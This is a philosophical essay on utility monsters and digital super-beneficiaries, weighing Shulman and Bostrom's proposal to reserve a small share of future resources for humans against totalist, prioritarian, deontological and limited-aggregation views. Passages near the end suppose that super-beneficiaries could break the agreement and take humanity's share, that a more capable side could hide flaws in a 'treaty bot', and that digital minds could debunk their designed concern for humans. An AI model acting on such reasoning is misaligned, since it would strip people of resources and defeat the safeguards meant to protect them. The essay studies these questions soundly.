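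The 90% figure is the doubtful one. On the square-root curve from the earlier allocation examples, people with a ten-thousandth of the resources would have a hundredth of the welfare. If welfare instead rose with the logarithm of resources, the compromise would be 90% as good for people as having everything only if an equal share of everything were 10<sup>40</sup> times what makes life just worth living. So the estimate is plausible only if extra wealth eventually does people almost no good. Still, 0.01% of an economy a million times larger than today's would be a hundred times everything we now produce, and most people would be delighted with that.

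In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest some minimum shares, with less confidence as the shares get larger: everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, each person should have a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and existing humanity should control perhaps 10% of the total. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of what the compromise would give them. The 10% share is a thousand times what the compromise would give.

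### What a strict totalist would do

Suppose the available resources could support 10<sup>12</sup> good human lives, and super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. The 0.01% reserved for humans would then support 10<sup>8</sup> lives. If super-beneficiaries had that share instead, it would produce as much welfare as 10<sup>11</sup> human lives, which is slightly fewer than the number of people ever born.

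A strict totalist has to count all of this as a loss, though someone who thinks people may give their own lives some priority need not. Totalists add up amounts of welfare, so the loss is no smaller for being only a ten-thousandth of the total. Anyone who would make a great effort to save 100 billion lives has the same reason to take back the human share.

In this example, the share is also too small to support everyone already alive. It would support 100 million people, and supporting all eight billion would take 0.8% of the resources.

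Now suppose nobody can guarantee either outcome. One plan has a 98% chance of achieving the compromise. Another has a 99% chance of giving super-beneficiaries everything. If either plan fails, the result is worth nothing. If the best outcome has a value of 1, the first plan has an expected value of 0.98 × 0.9999, or about 0.98, and the second has an expected value of 0.99. The totalist chooses the second plan, under which humanity gets nothing whether it succeeds or fails. The difference between the plans is worth about 10<sup>13</sup> human lives, a hundred times the value lost by giving humanity its share. A totalist would give up humanity's share to raise the chance of success by little more than one in 10,000.

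The same arithmetic can favour humanity. If people's resistance to losing everything cut the second plan's chance of success to 97%, the totalist would choose the compromise. But the prospect of resistance, like the risk of war, protects humans only while they can fight.

Hendrycks makes a similar objection in his essay for AI Frontiers, where he describes the compromise as giving AIs the cosmos and humans a terrarium. He argues that reserving a sliver for us still shows what utilitarians prioritize. He thinks that if they had to choose between humans and AIs, they would almost certainly choose AIs. The forced choice shows that he is right about strict totalists. He is less fair to Shulman and Bostrom, who defend the share as a wise compromise whether or not the true moral theory would recommend it.

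The essay also reports that the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humanity died out and blissful AIs spread through the cosmos, the loss would fall almost entirely under hx-risk. The distinction is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, because someone who cared only about humans would need it too.

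### Uncertainty about which theory is true

Most people who find totalism attractive are not certain of it. Someone unsure whether totalism is true or only human welfare counts could maximise expected value, weighting the stakes under each theory by the probability that it is true. Taking away humanity's 0.01% loses 10<sup>8</sup> lives if only humans count, and gains the equivalent of 10<sup>11</sup> lives, minus those 10<sup>8</sup>, if totalism is true. The person should therefore take the share from humans if they give totalism more than one chance in 1,000. In the forced choice, where the totalist's stakes are a hundred times larger, about one chance in 100,000 is enough.

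Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this problem is quite general. They consider adding a person to the world, risking extinction and colonising space. As the number of lives at stake grows, the option that totalists prefer eventually has the highest expected value, however unlikely one thinks totalism is. (If one also takes critical-level views seriously, the winner is a blend of those views and totalism.)

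In one of their examples, everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people in each century, the lower risk saves 700 million lives in expectation, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million. Someone who gives totalism a little more than a 1% chance of being true should therefore accept the sacrifice, even if they otherwise believe that only existing people matter. Giving weight to totalism protects humanity in this case, but the same reasoning would favor handing our resources to super-beneficiaries once they could make better use of them.

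To maximise expected value across theories, we need to compare how much is at stake on each. The calculations above assume that a unit of human welfare is worth the same on both theories. We could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on both. With only two options, we would then always choose the one favoured by the more probable theory, so someone who was 60% confident that only humans count would choose the compromise. Greaves and Ord think it very plausible that totalism would dominate some real decisions on the first method, but find the results of methods like the second much harder to predict.

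They accept that some readers will see these results as a reason to reject the whole approach. They reply that a 1% chance is not absurdly small, and that people sensibly insure their homes against less likely events. They also say that totalism overrides only mild preferences in their three cases. The second point does not help with the monster, because most people object very strongly to leaving humanity with nothing.

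Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a procedure that does not let large stakes dominate in this way. Each theory has an imagined representative, who receives a share of the available resources in proportion to the theory's probability. The representatives can spend their shares separately or trade. If several trades would benefit both sides, they choose the one that maximises the product of their gains, a rule from the mathematician John Nash. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million doesn't change which trade maximises the product, so a representative can't get more by insisting that the stakes are enormous.

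In one example, Jane wants to give away her savings and is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If she gives half to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. The representatives of both views would rather she spent everything on mosquito nets, so she should do that.

Someone who is 90% confident in totalism and 10% confident that only humans count would start by reserving 10% of resources for humans. To reach Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%, they would have to be 99.99% confident in totalism. But trade could change the division. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on total views, it doesn't matter where or when welfare occurs, so the influence of these views could mostly affect distant galaxies in the far future. Suppose that 1% of all resources are nearby and that the representative of the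 humans-only view cares only about those. At the start, this representative has 10% of the nearby resources, and the totalist has 90% of everything. If humans take everything nearby and the totalist takes the rest, the humans' representative gets ten times as much of what they care about, and the totalist's share rises to 99%.

The forced choice offers nothing to divide, but the two representatives can trade concessions across decisions. The totalist's representative would lose only about 1% by choosing the compromise, while the other representative would lose everything without it. A modest concession to the totalist's representative on some other decision should therefore be enough to secure the compromise.

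If totalism is true, ignoring the size of the stakes and reserving 10% for humans sacrifices the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> human lives in the example. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply with a case in which maximising expected value goes wrong. A donor is almost certain that a religion is false, but if it were true, a soul would be worth astronomically more than a life. Maximising expected value could then require the donor to give everything to save souls and nothing to prevent malaria. They acknowledge that philosophers still disagree about whether this is a mistake. Bargaining can protect humanity only from people who have some doubt about totalism, because someone who is certain of it has no other moral view to represent in the bargaining.

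### Group Prioritarianism

Hong, whose series of swaps ended with no humans left, proposes a theory that would block the swaps while still counting only welfare. Ordinary prioritarians consider how well off each individual is, but Hong's Group Prioritarianism considers how much welfare the individual's group has. We add up the welfare within each group, apply a curve that flattens as the total rises, and then add the results. When super-beneficiaries already have a vast amount of welfare between them, a small gain for humans can count for more than a large gain for super-beneficiaries.

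Suppose humans get x% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get y%, and that they turn these into x and 1,000y units of welfare. If the value of each group's welfare is its square root, the best division maximises √x + √(1,000y). At that division, a small increase in either group's share would add the same value, so 1/(2√x) = √1,000/(2√y). This gives y = 1,000x, so humans get about 0.1% of resources. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, humans would get about 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

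With a logarithm, the sum is log x + log(1,000y), which equals log x + log y + log 1,000. The super-beneficiaries' efficiency now only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best division, so each group gets half.

The choice of curve therefore determines whether humans get a thousandth of the future or half of it. Hong uses the square root because it is simple, but the theory doesn't establish which curve is correct. The square root also makes the human share less secure, because the share falls whenever engineers improve the super-beneficiaries, and would be 0.0001% at a millionfold advantage.

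The square root does not save humanity in the forced choice either. At 1,000-fold efficiency, the compromise scores 316.31 and giving super-beneficiaries everything scores 316.23, a difference of less than 0.03%. A 99% chance of giving them everything therefore ranks above a 98% chance of the compromise, as it does for a totalist.

A plain logarithm can't be used to score this choice, because it falls without limit as either group's welfare approaches zero. If we measure welfare in human lives and add one before taking the logarithm, the compromise scores higher, at about 53 compared with 34.5 for the alternative. But a theory with this curve would also require reserving about half of all resources for humans, which would reduce welfare by the equivalent of 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> human lives.

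The shares also depend on how we draw the groups. If everyone belongs to a single group, the theory becomes totalism, and if each being is its own group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. With the logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so ants would get as much as humans if each species were a group. If humans and super-beneficiaries are the only two groups, humans get half. Dividing super-beneficiaries into ten groups reduces the human share to an eleventh, and dividing humans into 200 nations instead raises it to 99.5%.

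Hong suggests that a division into groups matters when it helps explain large differences in welfare, though he doesn't offer a complete theory of groups. This criterion rules out dividing people by surname, but it might also split super-beneficiaries into several groups. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and those differences could produce enormous gaps in welfare. Hong also thinks we should test proposed groups against our intuitions about who ought to get what. That is reasonable when refining a theory, but if we draw the groups to give humanity a share, the theory can't independently support that share.

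Dividing a group can also seem to improve the world. If each group's score is the square root of its welfare, one group with 1,000 units scores 31.6, while two groups with 500 each score a total of 44.7. A society could then make things better by mildly oppressing bald people until they became a separate group. To avoid this, Hong holds that we can't rank outcomes that contain different groups. But this implies that creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse, and that a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one that also has super-beneficiaries.

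Another problem is that a small group can have low total welfare even when its members are well off. Hong imagines a handful of extremely rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The masses have more total welfare, so the theory can favour adding one mediocre life to the royals over doubling the welfare of everybody else. Hong suggests either measuring a group's welfare differently or accepting this result for the sake of human survival. A utilitarian willing to accept this result might reasonably ask why it is easier to accept than the utility monster.

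### Whether the agreement would last

Shulman and Bostrom consider it harder to make an agreement last than to describe a good one. Once super-beneficiaries exist in large numbers, they may think much faster than we do and control most of the economy. The two warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. In a society that ran 1,000 times as fast as ours, an upheaval that used to happen once a century would happen roughly every five weeks.

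Existing property rights would do little to protect humanity's share, because nearly all future resources are in space and belong to nobody. A society that reached them first could outgrow the others until it no longer needed their consent. An agreement that protected only what humans own today would therefore leave them with a shrinking fraction of all resources.

One proposal is the "treaty bot", an AI that both sides trust to enforce an agreement permanently. The two sides could build it together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't detect. Or the less capable side could build it and the more capable side could inspect it. That protects the less capable side from hidden flaws, as long as it can build a good enough enforcer. Humans would probably be the less capable side, so they would need to build the bot before they fell too far behind.

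Even if super-beneficiaries could safely break the agreement, they might think it wrong. Many moral theories treat having made a promise as a reason in itself to keep it. But for a total utilitarian, a promise is binding only when keeping it does more good than breaking it. Promising humans a share wins their cooperation, but once the agreement is made, breaking it would, in the example, gain the equivalent of about 10<sup>11</sup> human lives. A total utilitarian would therefore break it unless doing so destroyed trust that was worth more.

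Accepting the claim might leave humanity a secure share for a time. Today's best digital minds will one day be obsolete, and if they take everything from humans, they set a precedent for their successors to take everything from them. Ordinary, self-interested minds therefore have a good reason to respect the human share, but strict totalists have much less reason, since they would willingly make way for more efficient successors. Humanity would be safer if the super-beneficiaries did not accept the theory that supports their claims.

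The agreement must also be fair to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, their moral status doesn't depend on what they are made of or how they came into existence. An exact digital copy of a woman's mind would then have the same status as the woman. If the copy asked for part of the human share, we couldn't refuse just because it runs on a computer. But copies could exhaust the share just as they would a basic income, so the agreement would have to limit copying or reserve the share for people alive at a certain date and a limited number of descendants.

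Bostrom and Shulman say that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that there may be practical reasons to restrict illegally mass-produced minds. They also compare a protected human share with the support societies give to minorities that are expensive to maintain, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. These examples suggest that such a share is permissible, but not that it would be permanent. A parliament can stop funding a royal family, and in the example, continuing to support humans would mean giving up the equivalent of 100 billion lives.

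### Designing minds to agree

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humanity could create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the agreement and pass this wish on to the minds they design. This would prevent conflict over humanity's share, because the beings most able to take it would not want to.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether it is ethical to design digital minds to respect human interests by asking what we would think of doing the same to children. Parents teach their children to respect them and the institutions they live under, but many people would object to genetic changes that made children do so. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. Programmers have to choose some goals for a digital mind, whereas parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone. Engineered loyalty might also conflict with a child's deeper wishes and leave her guilty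 or frustrated, while a well-designed digital mind could respect human interests without inner struggle.

These points show that giving a mind goals doesn't necessarily wrong it, but they don't show that its agreement makes the terms fair. Engineers could also design a mind that was glad to be a slave. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not protect AIs when someone has engineered it, and that we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable even if those minds would approve of their creation. The compromise is easier to defend because its terms are generous: minds that receive 99.99% of all resources have little to complain about, whether or not someone designed them to be content.

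Designed agreement may also be less stable than it looks. An intelligent mind could discover that engineers made it care about humans to protect human interests, and that they would have done so whether or not humans deserved a share. It could then use a debunking argument against its own concern, just as utilitarians use one against our intuition about the monster. The argument might change its mind if it only believed that humans deserve a share, but need not weaken its concern if it cared about us independently of that belief. Parents can know that evolution made them love their children and still love them.

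## Whether one can accept some of the claims and refuse others

Someone can accept totalism but reject the duty to do what is best, which total utilitarianism adds. If nobody has that duty, humans may be entitled to keep a share of resources whether or not super-beneficiaries agree. Philosophers have proposed several limits on such duties, mostly with conflicts between humans in mind. In those conflicts, one person rarely gains a thousand times what another loses, so a limit that works well among humans may fail against a utility monster.

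### Giving one's own interests extra weight

In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give our own interests more weight than a stranger's. In its simplest form, we may refuse a sacrifice unless others would gain more than our own loss multiplied by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 100 and a farmer would lose 1 unit of welfare by giving up a sack of grain. She may keep it if a stranger would gain 50 units from it, but she must give it to a monster that would gain 1,000. With a factor of 2,000 she could keep the sack from that monster, but she would have to give it to one that would gain 3,000.

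The prerogative can still make a big difference to how much people keep. In an earlier example, the monster gained 10 units of welfare from each unit of a resource, and each person was left with 0.0025 units of the resource. If people may give their own welfare 100 times as much weight as the monster's, they can keep 25 units each. But if the monster gained 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of the resource, they would again keep only 0.0025 each, even with the prerogative.

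A fixed factor doesn't protect the farmer's life either. If she has 40 good years left, she may refuse to die to give someone else up to 4,000 good years. If a monster would gain 80,000 good years by eating her, that gain is far above the limit.

Some people think there is a limit to what morality can demand of anyone, however much others would gain. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu imagines that you could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain each by suffering one more second of it yourself. It seems that you must. Yet Wu thinks you may refuse decades of pain, no matter how many people it would spare an hour. If each extra second spares another hundred people, others gain 360,000 times what you lose, whether you suffer for one second or for a billion, which is about 32 years. So a rule that you must accept a loss whenever others gain more than a fixed multiple of it cannot explain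 both judgements.

A cap on how much anyone must give up over a lifetime can explain why one may accept some of the monster's claims and refuse others, and it would hold however much the monster stood to gain. But the cap works only if earlier sacrifices count towards it. If a farmer judges each request on its own, a monster that asks for one sack at a time will end up with her whole harvest.

Scheffler's prerogative frees the farmer only from a duty to give. He held that doing what is best is always permissible, so on his view a neighbour may take her grain and feed it to the monster. To rule that out, the farmer needs a right to her grain as well as permission to keep it. The prerogative is also little help with public money, since an official who hands it out gives up nothing of her own.

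### Rights that yield when enough is at stake

Threshold deontologists believe that it is wrong to violate people's rights even when doing so would do more good, unless enough is at stake. They might forbid killing one person to save five but allow killing one to save a million. Nozick wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

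Suppose the threshold for killing someone is 1,000 lives, or 40,000 good years if each person saved has 40 years left. The monster that gains 80,000 good years from eating a villager may then do so. If we raise the threshold to a million lives, the monster has to gain more than 40 million good years. Since nothing limits how much Nozick's monster can gain, it can pass any finite threshold.

Beings that people might build would have limits, so a high threshold could be enough in practice. In an earlier example, digital minds got 1,200 times as much welfare as a human from the same energy. They would pass a threshold of 1,000 to one but not a million to one. But it is hard to explain why the threshold lies at one number rather than another. If we choose it only after learning how efficient super-beneficiaries are, we may just be choosing a number so that humans win.

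A threshold deontologist can also say that rights may be overridden only to prevent harm, not to provide extra happiness. Nozick's blissful monster could then never justify eating the villager, however much it gained. But relieving the agony in which Chappell's monster starts could meet the threshold, and so could saving a billion digital minds whose owners were about to delete them.

### Rights that never yield

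An absolute right holds however much others would gain by violating it. If the villagers have an absolute right not to be killed, no gain to the monster could justify killing them. But suppose one person's blood contains the only antibody to a plague, and taking enough of it to save a million others would kill that person. An absolute right forbids this too. Anyone who thinks a million lives would justify the killing has accepted that the right gives way when the gain to others is large enough, and must then explain why a monster's gain could never be that large.

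Absolute rights are also hard to apply to risk. As Wu observes, people routinely expose others to a tiny chance of death to help someone, for example by driving to get that person aspirin. A right that forbade all such risks would forbid driving. Suppose instead that the right allows any activity that adds less than one in a million to each person's annual chance of dying. A power station that runs the monster's pleasure machines could then expose all eight billion of us to a risk just below that limit. It would kill nearly 8,000 people a year without violating anyone's right, and ten such stations would kill nearly 80,000.

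An absolutist could respond by limiting the total risk that each person faces from everyone else's activities. But then the monster's power stations would compete with our cars for the same allowance of risk. Someone would have to decide whose activities mattered more, and a total utilitarian would say the monster's.

Absolute property rights protect whoever holds the property, including the monster. If super-beneficiaries lawfully acquire nearly everything in space, and humans later run out of food, these rights forbid the humans from taking even a loaf of bread from them. Humans gain from such rights only while they own enough to live on.

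### Ignoring claims that are too weak

Limited aggregation, also known as partial aggregation, restricts which claims we may add together. Frances Kamm outlined one version, and Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed it in detail. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, introduces the idea with a health service that must choose between saving one young adult from death and preventing many cases of paraplegia. He thinks it should prevent the paraplegia if there are enough cases, but that it should save the life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache for a day.

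In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave both of these answers. Only 4% agreed with the utilitarian that enough headaches would also outweigh the life. Voorhoeve warns that this sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers.

On his view, a claim is stronger the more its holder would gain and the worse off the holder would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignore irrelevant claims.

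Voorhoeve uses the idea behind Scheffler's prerogative to decide which claims are relevant. On his view, a claim is relevant if someone with that claim, favouring themselves as much as morality allows, could put their own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. Paraplegia is relevant to death because you may save yourself from it rather than save a stranger's life, but a headache is not, since you may not cure your own headache and let the stranger die.

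Limited aggregation protects one person with a great deal at stake from a crowd of people who each have very little at stake. When a utility monster competes with humans, the monster is the one with a great deal at stake.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 loaves. Giving one to each of 1,000 people would raise each person's welfare by 2 units, while giving them all to a single being would raise its welfare by 1 unit per loaf, or 1,000 in total. A totalist would feed the people, because they would gain 2,000 in total. But if we may count our own interests at most 100 times as much as a stranger's, none of these people may put a gain of 2 ahead of someone else's gain of 1,000. Their claims are therefore all irrelevant, and the single being gets every loaf, even though it gains less from each loaf than a human does and so isn't a utility monster.

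Limited aggregation can therefore favour the monster more than totalism does. It would favour one being that would gain 1,000 units over any number of people who would each gain 2, even eight billion.

Defenders can reply that we may refuse to give a stranger extra bliss more readily than we may refuse to save their life. If I may keep my loaf no matter how much bliss it would give the monster, my claim to it remains relevant. That seems right to me about bliss, but it only means that the planner adds up the human claims and compares the total with the monster's. The monster still wins if its gain is large enough. The reply also doesn't apply to a monster in agony, whose claim could make all our claims to the loaves irrelevant.

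People's claims to stay alive are more likely to remain relevant, because many people think nobody has to die for a stranger, whatever the stranger would gain. Voorhoeve also discusses only whom a public service should help, not whom it may harm. So someone can use limited aggregation to decide who gets the loaves and still hold that the villagers have a right not to be eaten.

*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a forum post, finds a similar problem in farming. A person might gain more from a lifetime of eating meat than any single short-lived farm animal loses. If the difference is large enough, a partial aggregationist should accept the losses of any number of such animals. Suppose one person gains 1,000 units and each of 10,000 animals loses 1. The animals lose ten times as much in total, but each animal's claim is too weak to count against the person's. The post doubts that the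 difference is large enough on existing farms, but points out that farmers could increase it by shortening each animal's life, even if they then had to raise more animals.

In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer develops a version in which the person with the strongest claim has a veto. They can stop us from counting claims that are irrelevant to their own if counting those claims would keep us from helping them. Steuwer argues that it would be disrespectful to tell a dying person that we can't save them because we are busy curing headaches. This is a persuasive account of what we owe to the dying, but if the monster has the strongest claim, it can use the veto to stop the planner from counting the 1,000 people who want bread.

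### Giving extra weight to the worse off

Voorhoeve's view already gives some extra weight to the claims of people who are worse off, and a defender could increase that weight to protect humans. Suppose we measure the strength of a claim by how much satisfying it would raise the square root of the claimant's welfare. A human who would go from 4 to 5 has a claim of about 0.24, and a monster at a million who would gain 1,000 has a claim of about 0.5. This weighting reduces the monster's claim from 1,000 times as strong as the human's to about twice as strong, so the human's claim becomes relevant again.

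If the monster would gain more than about 48,000, its claim is again over 100 times as strong as the human's, and the human's claim no longer counts. Voorhoeve notes that a large gain can give someone moderately well off a stronger claim than a small gain gives someone badly off.

Under this weighting, as under ordinary prioritarianism, we can refuse every happy monster's claims only if there is a limit to how much one being's happiness can count. A limit for each being is easier to defend than a limit on the combined value of everybody's claims. Steuwer rejects a combined limit because it implies that after saving enough people from serious harm, we would have almost no reason to save another. But even with a limit for each being, many super-beneficiaries together could outweigh humanity.

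Giving extra weight to the worse off also makes a suffering monster's claim even stronger, which Chappell mentions as a difficulty for prioritarians. A ceiling on happiness does not prevent this.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that limited aggregation has unacceptable results when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) explains the problem using an example of two hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and ward B has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger. If lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death, the hospital should help ward A.

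Now 100 patients who will each lose a limb join ward A, and five join ward B. Suppose lost limbs are relevant to a death, and four of them balance it. The hospital can first compare ward B's five limbs with the death in ward A, which they outweigh. It can then compare the 1,000 fingers with the 100 limbs, which the fingers outweigh. The hospital should therefore switch to ward B, although ward A has received twenty times as many new patients with the same injury. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can imply this.

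A limited aggregationist can avoid the switch by comparing claims in a different order, but then combining two decisions can reverse both. Suppose the hospital should save five limbs rather than one life, and 1,000 fingers rather than 100 people from paraplegia. If it has to choose between saving the one life and the 100 people from paraplegia, and saving all the limbs and fingers, it should now save the life and prevent the paraplegia.

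Horton illustrates this with two pairs of buttons, one on your left and one on your right. If your arms are too short to reach both sides at once, you should save the limbs and then the fingers. If your arms were slightly longer, you could press two buttons at once and save the dying person and the people facing paraplegia. It is hard to believe that whom you should save depends on the length of your arms.

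Hart shows that every version of limited aggregation has to allow reversals of this kind. He argues that this isn't fatal, because we accept similar reversals elsewhere. For example, a football team can lose even if each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position. He proposes comparing each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. When the groups combine, this means comparing the limbs with the paraplegia, which leaves nothing to outweigh the death. He also argues that the buttons present two separate decisions whenever pressing one leaves the other choice open, regardless of how long your arms are.

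These replies show that limited aggregation can be a coherent account of whom to rescue, though economists have found related conflicts. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) proves that, if we prefer outcomes that are better for everyone, a principle that lets enough people's gains outweigh a loss can conflict with even a minimal limit on such trade-offs. A principle based on the proportion of people who gain can avoid that conflict. Rüger (2020) proposes a more modest form of limited aggregation, in which very strong individual claims can stand in the way of the best outcome. This fits well with accepting totalism but rejecting a duty to do what is best, though a monster's claim could also stand in the way of an outcome that was best for humans.

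Who gets the loaves also depends on how we divide the decision. If the planner hands them out one at a time, each goes to a human, who would gain 2 units from it while the other being would gain 1. If the planner decides about all 1,000 at once, they all go to the other being. Horton raised a similar problem in 2020, using a long series of choices that each cure one headache at a tiny risk of killing someone. Wu replies that other plausible moral views face the same conflict, including the view that we must accept each extra second of pain but not decades of it. Wu thinks we have to choose between judging each decision on its own and judging the whole plan. Because that choice determines who gets the loaves, it can't be left to whoever draws up the agenda.

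The planner would also have far more than two options, such as giving 600 loaves to the people and 400 to the other being. Van Gils accepts an objection by Johanna Privitera to applying Voorhoeve's view in such cases. On Voorhoeve's view, people with very weak claims should withdraw them so that the person with the strongest claim gets help. But if a third group would get the help instead, and its claims don't take priority over theirs, they have no reason to withdraw. Van Gils concludes that the view applies only when there are two groups to choose between, so it is a poor guide to dividing the world's resources.

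### Granting only what nobody owns

The most modest way to accept some of the claims is to grant the monster only resources that nobody owns, as in Chappell's case of the unallocated pile. Whether someone can stop there depends on why they grant that much. If they let the monster have minerals on the seabed because it would gain the most from them, the same reason applies to a public forest, a budget surplus or the estate of someone who died without heirs. It applies to private savings too, unless they also accept a right to property. If they let the monster have the minerals only because taking them violates nobody's rights, they have a reason to stop at private property. But then it doesn't matter how much the monster gains, and a human who reached the minerals first would have just as good a claim.

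Even if people have a firm right to their private property, the monster can still claim a great deal. In the United States, the federal government owns more than a quarter of the land, and governments in rich countries commonly spend around 40% of national income. Officials must decide who should benefit from this land and money, and the monster can argue that it would benefit most. Digital minds could argue the same about a basic income. Private property also depends on laws about tax, patents and inheritance, and a person's right to what she owns today doesn't settle what those laws should be when her grandchildren inherit it.

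Future wealth is harder still to divide into owned and unowned. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 19 times as large after a century, so most of what people own by then did not exist at the start. Landowners and investors can argue that the new wealth came from what they already owned, but if it came from asteroids and sunlight, the monster can argue that those belonged to nobody. If such resources were worth 10,000 times as much as everything humans own, granting the monster only what is unowned would give it 99.99% of the total, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

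Under Nozick's own theory of property, nobody may take something unowned if this leaves others worse off than if it had remained free for everyone to use. In his example, nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. This condition could stop the monster from claiming all the sunlight. But it also limits human ownership, so we could not keep the last water hole for ourselves while the monster died of thirst.

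Granting unowned resources to the monster also gives people a reason to create one. A company that wanted an asteroid could build a being that would enjoy it more than anyone else would, then manage the asteroid on the being's behalf. Someone who accepts the monster's claim to unowned resources but rejects its claim to be created would have to support a ban on building such beings, or deny resources to any being built in order to claim them. The second policy would be hard on a conscious being that had no say in why it was made.

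### Which limits survive a larger monster

| Position | What the monster can get | What sets the limit | Does the limit hold against a larger monster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerogative with a fixed factor | Anything from which it gains enough more than the giver loses | The factor | No |
| Prerogative with a lifetime cap | Sacrifices up to the cap, and anything third parties take for it | The most that morality can demand of one person | Yes, if past sacrifices count |
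| Threshold deontology | Anything, once enough is at stake | The threshold | No, unless only preventing harm counts and the monster isn't suffering |
| Absolute rights | Anything it can get without violating a right | Which rights people have, and how much risk they allow | Yes |
| Limited aggregation | Anything for which competing claims are too weak or add up to too little | How far people may favour themselves | No, and more human claims become irrelevant |
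| Limited aggregation with extra weight for the worse off | Less if it is happy, more if it is suffering | How quickly the weight falls as welfare rises | Only against a single happy monster, and only with a ceiling |
| Unowned resources only | Whatever nobody owns | Property rights | Yes, though humans' share of the total may shrink |

A person can combine several of these limits. She might let the monster have the seabed, pay up to a tenth of her income to support it, and hold that nobody may kill a villager to feed it. This position is consistent and resembles how many people think about their duties to distant strangers. But she can't defend it by appealing to welfare alone, since exceeding any of her limits could produce more welfare.

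A limit on what the monster can take holds against every larger monster only if, beyond some point, the size of the monster's gain makes no difference. A lifetime cap protects the farmer from a monster in ecstasy for this reason. But once she has reached the cap, she also owes nothing more to a monster in agony, even if its suffering doubles. Someone who wants to resist every happy monster but still respond to any amount of suffering has to treat the two differently, for example by limiting how much one being's happiness counts but not how much its suffering counts. The monster could then be justified in taking all of a village's food to avoid a long enough torment, but not to gain any amount of bliss.
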